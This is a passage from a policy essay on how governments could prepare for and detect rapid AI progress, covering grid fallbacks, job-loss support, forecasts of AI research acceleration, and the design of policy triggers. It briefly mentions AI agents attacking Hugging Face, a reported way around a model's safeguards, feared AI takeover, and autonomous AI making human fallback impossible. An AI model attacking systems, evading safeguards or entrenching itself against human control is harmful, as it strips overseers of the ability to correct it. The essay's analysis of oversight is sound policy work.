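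The grid probably fails at least two of the tests. People cannot react within seconds, so grids already rely on automatic devices that disconnect equipment when something goes wrong. A human fallback would mean running the grid more slowly and cautiously, with larger reserves. Ukraine did something similar in December 2015, when hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers. Workers drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand, restoring power within hours.

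An autonomous AI might remove that possibility by being efficient. It could run the grid with smaller reserves and coordinate millions of batteries and car chargers, which no control room could manage by hand. People would become less able to replace it as it worked better. This supports the view, shared by both camps, that current AI should not control critical systems autonomously.

Grid companies can use AI in ways they can reverse. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) reports that China has rapidly deployed AI in power grids, ports and hospitals. "Deployed" can cover anything from forecasting the next day's demand to operating switches. A grid company could use AI to forecast demand or suggest actions to an operator, while simple, separate devices blocked any dangerous command. The company would lose some efficiency but could switch the AI off the same day.

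### Preparing for sudden job loss

Whole economies also need a fallback if many people lose their jobs at once. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by only 0.7 percent over three years, while employees expected a 0.5 percent increase. Narayanan doubts that a lab breakthrough will suddenly put everyone out of work. Both camps in the Asterisk essay expect that, before strong AGI, people whose tasks AI takes over can probably move to other tasks, but strong AGI could learn those tasks too.

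The Covid pandemic showed how quickly governments can support incomes if the administrative systems already exist. Britain announced its furlough scheme on 20 March 2020 and opened it to claims a month later. The scheme, which paid up to 80 percent of furloughed workers' wages, could start quickly because the tax authority already received regular payroll data. In the United States, Congress added a flat $600 a week to unemployment benefits, partly because many states' old computer systems could not calculate a percentage of each person's former pay.

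Furlough schemes would be the wrong model for permanent automation, because they pay employers to keep workers whose jobs are expected to return. Payments to individuals would work better for both temporary and permanent job losses. Accurate records and modern payment systems would help in any recession, so building them is close to a no-regret policy. A legislature could also pass a rule now to extend unemployment benefits automatically when unemployment rises sharply. The rule would cost little until it was triggered, and an end date for each extension would make it easy to reverse.

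A new benefit system would probably arrive too late. In 2010, Britain announced Universal Credit, which merged six benefits into one, and planned to finish the change by 2017. It was still moving people onto the new system in 2025. Retraining takes less time, but in the fast case a two-year course might prepare someone for a job that AI could do by the time they graduate.

Paying for the support is harder still, since most governments depend heavily on taxing wages. Suppose wages make up 60 percent of national income and profits 40 percent, with taxes of 30 percent on wages and 15 percent on profits. The government collects 24 percent of national income. If AI moves a third of all wages into profits, revenue falls to 21 percent just as more people need help. To restore the lost revenue, the economy would have to grow by 20 percent, with all the growth in taxable profits. A country whose AI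 suppliers were all foreign might collect no tax on those profits.

Replacing lost wage taxes would take a far larger tax on AI companies than the one Narayanan and Kapoor suggest to fund journalism and the arts. Companies can also move profits between countries, so governments would need to cooperate. More than 130 countries and territories agreed on a minimum tax for large multinational companies in October 2021, but the first began applying it only in 2024. Governments could borrow to cover the first year or two of sudden job loss, as they did in the pandemic. But a new tax agreement would take longer than that unless they started negotiating before the jobs disappeared.

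## Noticing the fast case and changing course in time

A government must be ready to change other policies besides taxes before it is sure the change is needed. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to stay ready to change course on competition and openness. That advice is reasonable only for a government that can finish the change in time for it to do some good.

A switch has four steps. Somebody has to detect that transformative AI is close, and enough of the people in charge have to agree that the evidence is good. Someone then needs the legal authority to act, and officials and companies have to carry out the new policy. The switch comes in time if

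D + G + L + I < T

The letters on the left stand for the months needed for detection, agreement, legal authority and implementation. *T* is the number of months from the first sign to the last date on which the new policy would help. That date can come well before transformative AI arrives. For open weights, it is the day a developer publishes the first model that is too dangerous to be public.

### Adding up the delays

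Suppose the first clear sign appears at the start of December 2026. One government has made no preparations, while another has already agreed on what would count as a sign, passed a law that takes effect when the sign appears, and trained the staff. The durations in this example are invented.

| Step (months) | Starting from nothing | Prepared in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 4 | 2 |
| Agreement | 6 | 1 |
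| Legal authority | 9 | 0 |
| Implementation | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 25 | 6 |

| Last useful date | Time left | Starting from nothing | Prepared in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 13 months | 12 months late | 7 months to spare |
| Middle of 2028 | 19 months | 6 months late | 13 months to spare |
| End of 2029 | 37 months | 12 months to spare | 31 months to spare |

The unprepared government could save time by drafting the law while experts still argue about the evidence. If those two steps overlapped completely, the total would fall to 19 months, which is still 6 months too long to finish by the end of 2027. Better detection would help less, because even if the government noticed the sign on the first day, it would need 21 months for the remaining steps. A government that focuses on forecasting and leaves the law for later is therefore working on the smaller part of the delay.

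### Signs that might separate the two cases

Automation of AI research should be the earliest sign, since it begins inside the companies. The best evidence so far is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which the evaluation group's staff spent eleven weeks at the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times, and guesses that AI causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

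The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

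Outsiders cannot settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed information that could help other developers go faster. That is a legitimate worry, but it leaves governments to act on a conclusion when they may not have seen the main evidence for it.

A doubling of overall progress would mean researchers are working far more than twice as fast, as Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from better methods and more computing power. If only the methods speed up, they have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, or 4 to 9 times. Good ideas also get harder to find, so she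 puts today's labour speed-up at perhaps 10 times, with great uncertainty.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which seems to confirm her estimate, but self-reports are poor evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the sample size and wording of the company's staff survey, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

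General capability is easier to track. Epoch AI found in September that the best score on its index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, beating the previous record by five points, a gain that would take about four months at that rate. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it about a week later. Both scores are above the earlier trend, but two releases are too few to establish a new trend.

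Public scores can also hide an acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at released models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace, but that reading fails once unreleased models are included.

Completed work is a better sign than benchmark scores, if somebody can measure it. Even the forecasters at the AI Futures Project now put less weight on one popular benchmark, the length of coding task that AI can finish. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, point out that nobody knows what length would correspond to full automation of coding, or whether any would. They now prefer estimates of how much AI speeds up software engineers. For work outside the laboratories, one simple test is to count how many ordinary jobs AI finishes without correction, such as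 booking a flight, an example both camps use.

Economic effects are the most visible sign and probably the last to appear. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Growth has since become less even. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's annualised revenue had been roughly flat for two months. Revenue also depends on prices and on how quickly customers adopt AI, so it can rise quickly without any automation of research. Employment figures would be more convincing, but a government that waited for mass unemployment might not have time to change course.

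### What would change each camp's mind

In their joint essay in Asterisk, the two camps said they were still working together on metrics that would show which camp's predicted future was coming before it arrived. One reader asked what evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's view. The camps' other statements partly answer that question.

Narayanan and Kapoor have written that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely "if RSI [recursive self-improvement] is achieved". In the July 2026 keynote published by AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan kept that condition and described a discontinuity that makes AI's future impacts look very different from its past ones.

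That condition is a fair test of a theory but would be a poor early warning. A company could double the speed of its research without any visible effect on the economy, and Narayanan could still say, without contradicting himself, that the framework held. By the time the impacts looked different, the government in the example would have lost many of its 13 months. He gave the talk four months before METR's findings appeared, so he was not responding to them.

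The AI Futures Project publishes its median dates and has moved them in both directions. In April 2025, the medians of Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Thomas Larsen were 2028, 2031 and 2031. By that November, their medians for strong AGI were 2030, 2035 and 2033. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the AI 2027 scenario's pace, which they later raised to about 75 percent. Their forecasts therefore move later when progress on their metrics is slow and earlier when they measure a speed-up in AI research.

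### Scoring the predictions of November 2025

The joint essay also contains forecasts that both camps shared. Several can already be checked, at least provisionally.

| Shared prediction | Evidence by early December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AI could match experts on all the main 2025 benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | Models have largely solved many of them | On course |
| AI will spread fairly gradually until strong AGI arrives | US businesses using AI rose from 17.3 to 24.6 percent in ten and a half months | Right so far |
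| Before strong AGI, automating parts of AI research will speed up the whole, but not dramatically | Progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as before | In doubt |
| In early 2029, AI will not be able to discover new science independently | AI proved major open conjectures in 2026 | Wrong for mathematics |
| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | The AI Futures Project now thinks it may well arrive sooner | Open, but no longer clearly shared |

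The prediction about science failed more than two years early, if mathematics counts as science. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). On 2 December, Anthropic posted a counterexample that settles the decades-old invariant subspace problem. An internal model found the argument and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, according to the mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

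These proofs don't settle which camp is right, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be limited mainly by its need for real-world feedback, and mathematics requires very little of that. A computer can check a proof in hours, while a drug trial takes years. But the proofs count against the idea that people will remain essential for original insight. AI research falls between mathematics and drug trials, since its experiments run on computers but need a lot of expensive computing power.

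The prediction about research speed matters more for policy. It was based on the expectation that when AI automates one part of research, some other part will delay the rest. METR's estimate suggests such delays have not slowed Anthropic much so far. The figure of 1.4 for all developers would fit the prediction better.

### The November forecast and its critics

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published, Lifland and colleagues sharply revised their forecasts, moving the date when AI replaces a company's research staff up to 2027. They call AI at that level a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning that a company would choose it over the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

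They calculate from METR's findings that AI alone is making progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Several methods then lead to similar dates:

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rising share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
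| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Run the project's full model, keeping only cases with the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement is weaker than it looks because all four methods rely on information from Anthropic. If the company's index exaggerates the acceleration, or its staff overestimate their own speed-up, several of the dates would shift together. The project's model had also predicted badly. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up this large by November. The forecasters say they published quickly and may have made errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusion.

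Some people who take the danger seriously think the update toward short timelines went too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 percent, though not far below, and worries that people are treating a possibility as the baseline. He advises against any plan that would fail if the crucial events came that soon, or if they came later. By Mowshowitz's account, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano is more alarmed, sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause.

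In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says he now thinks it much more likely that AI will soon fully automate AI research. He is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence, because that depends on how strong the feedback loop is when computing power stays fixed. Doubts about that loop predate METR's findings. Naam (2026) set out a sceptic's view of recursive self-improvement in September, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*.

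A government cannot rebuild its policy every time a forecast moves. In August, the same group had reported that its timelines had barely changed. Officials who planned around that update would have had to start again in November. Governments would be safer deciding in advance which measurements matter and how policy should respond to them.

### How fast governments moved in 2026

Two events in 2026 tested how quickly the US government could respond. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview in April, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

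| Date | Government action | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May | CAISI announces agreements to test models before release | Agreement with companies |
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order on early access to powerful models | Voluntary for developers |
| 5 June | National security memorandum on AI | Sets deadlines for federal agencies |
| 12 June | Commerce Department restricts foreign access to two Anthropic models | Binding at once, lifted by 9 July |
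| 29 September | White House presents a "super intelligence" order and an industry accord | Emphasis on cooperation over regulation |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack | A court could impose penalties or changes |

The government made statements and agreements within weeks. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported the May agreements about a month after Mythos Preview appeared. The June order came within two months of the model's release. However, Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a release. In October, 133 days after the order, Conner complained that the resulting framework was still unpublished.

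The response to the Hugging Face attack was no faster. The September order and accord came at least two months later, and *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. California's lawsuit, reported by the Los Angeles Times, came roughly four months after the attack, and the court may take much longer to decide it. Most of the binding duties on developers come from state and European laws that were in place before either event.

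The Commerce Department's June restriction was the exception. It took effect the same day because the department already had the authority and did not need anyone else's agreement, so *G* and *L* were close to zero. But the speed did not make it a good decision. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* traces the restriction to concerns that Amazon's chief executive had raised with the White House about a way around one model's safeguards. Anthropic called the flaw narrow and said models already on the market carried the same risk. The restriction also cut off allied governments that were using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems.

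Without preparation, a government may therefore be slow to pass new laws and hasty in using the powers it already has. Two days before the restriction, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders and described the government's policy machinery as "slow and rickety".

### Designing a trigger

A trigger is an if-then rule of the kind Winter and Bullock suggest. It needs a threshold, someone to check whether it has been crossed, a consequence that follows automatically, and an expiry date. The June restriction had none of these in any clear form.

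| Part | The June restriction | A trigger written in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A reported way around one model's safeguards | AI makes research at any developer twice as fast as before |
| Measurer | Officials, after a competitor's warning | An outside evaluator who sees the unredacted data |
| Consequence | No access for foreigners, so Anthropic switched two models off for everyone | A hold on new open weights near the frontier, and monthly reports to the government |
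| Expiry | Officials lifted it within four weeks | Six months, unless the legislature renews it |

The second column is only an illustration, but Anthropic has a similar threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules it sets for itself. According to Cotra, Anthropic crosses the threshold when it sees or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

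In practice, Anthropic and outside observers disagreed about whether the company had crossed the threshold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same document gave a central estimate just under 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, while Cotra read METR's evidence as showing that it already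 had.

The threshold was quite precise, but the policy left the company to judge its own position, and an estimate can stay just below 2 for a long time. So a trigger also has to specify how to treat uncertainty. METR's index estimate is 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so a rule based on the central estimate would not fire. A rule that fires when the top of the interval passes 2 would have fired already, and one that requires the bottom of the interval to pass 2 might not fire for a long time.

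### False alarms and missed alarms

The right level of certainty depends on what the trigger does. Suppose a false alarm costs *F* and a missed alarm costs *M*, and let *q* be the probability that the danger is real. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*F*, and not acting has an expected cost of *qM*. Acting is better if

*q* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If an unnecessary six-month hold on open weights does 3 points of harm and a missed alarm does 27, the government should impose the hold once *q* passes 10 percent. If an unnecessary halt to large training runs does 60 points of harm and the damage it could prevent is 90, the government should wait until *q* passes 40 percent. Different measures therefore need different thresholds, so that reversible, less harmful ones start early and more harmful ones require stronger evidence.

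Frequent testing makes false alarms more likely. If each quarterly test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in five years is 64 percent. Requiring two positive results in a row would reduce that to under 5 percent, provided the errors are independent, but it would add three months to detection. In the fast case, those three months could be a quarter of the time left. If a positive result triggers only a mild consequence, it is better to act on the first one and cancel if the second test is negative.

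False alarms also erode political support, because people who have lived through two unnecessary holds will resist a third. Putting an expiry date on each hold limits this damage. The trigger itself should not expire, because in the slow case it would lapse before transformative AI came close.

Missed alarms are harder to notice. The measurer might follow the wrong company, or AI might speed up research in ways the benchmarks don't capture. Letting any one of several signs start the mild consequence reduces this risk but causes more false alarms.

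### Progress nobody outside can see

All of this depends on information from inside the companies. METR's staff began work on 12 August and published on 5 November, 85 days later. If progress is twice as fast as before, Anthropic made as much progress in that time as it would have made in about five and a half months at the old rate. METR also had Anthropic's permission to study it, and a trigger that relies on permission would miss a company that refuses.

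A legislature could remove the incentive to refuse access by treating any large developer that does so as if it had crossed the threshold. It could also let a public regulator publish its conclusions while keeping most of the details confidential, as Anthropic let METR do with its highest-level conclusions, provided the regulator's own staff saw everything. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full findings. That would be quicker, but it would inform Congress only once, and a trigger needs new measurements every few months.

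### Lobbying against the switch

Companies that would lose money from a switch will try to prevent it. CIO Dive reports that President Trump abandoned an earlier version of the June order after industry pushback and signed the final one two weeks later. The White House was also divided. According to AEI, the economic adviser Kevin Hassett suggested that new models might have to be proven safe before release, "just like an FDA drug", and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, walked this back the same evening.

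Industry objections may be correct, since early rules often work badly. But debating them after the warning threshold is crossed uses up the time the warning was meant to provide. If crossing the threshold changes the policy automatically, companies then have to persuade the legislature to change it back. Setting the threshold early also helps, because companies don't yet know which of them will reach it first.

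Lobbyists could still weaken the measurer by getting its budget cut or its head replaced. One reader of Bullock's summary of radical optionality argued that a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling, which lets the president fire the Federal Trade Commission's commissioners at will, makes independent expertise harder to build. A legislature could reduce the danger by funding the measurer for several years at a time, requiring two evaluators from separate institutions, and having the mild consequence take effect automatically if a scheduled measurement does not appear.

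Companies might not oppose every trigger. Bullock expects that a sudden acceleration could cause public demand for regulation to surge, and that companies would then prefer a government that can act competently and in a targeted way. The June restriction gives Anthropic a concrete reason to agree.
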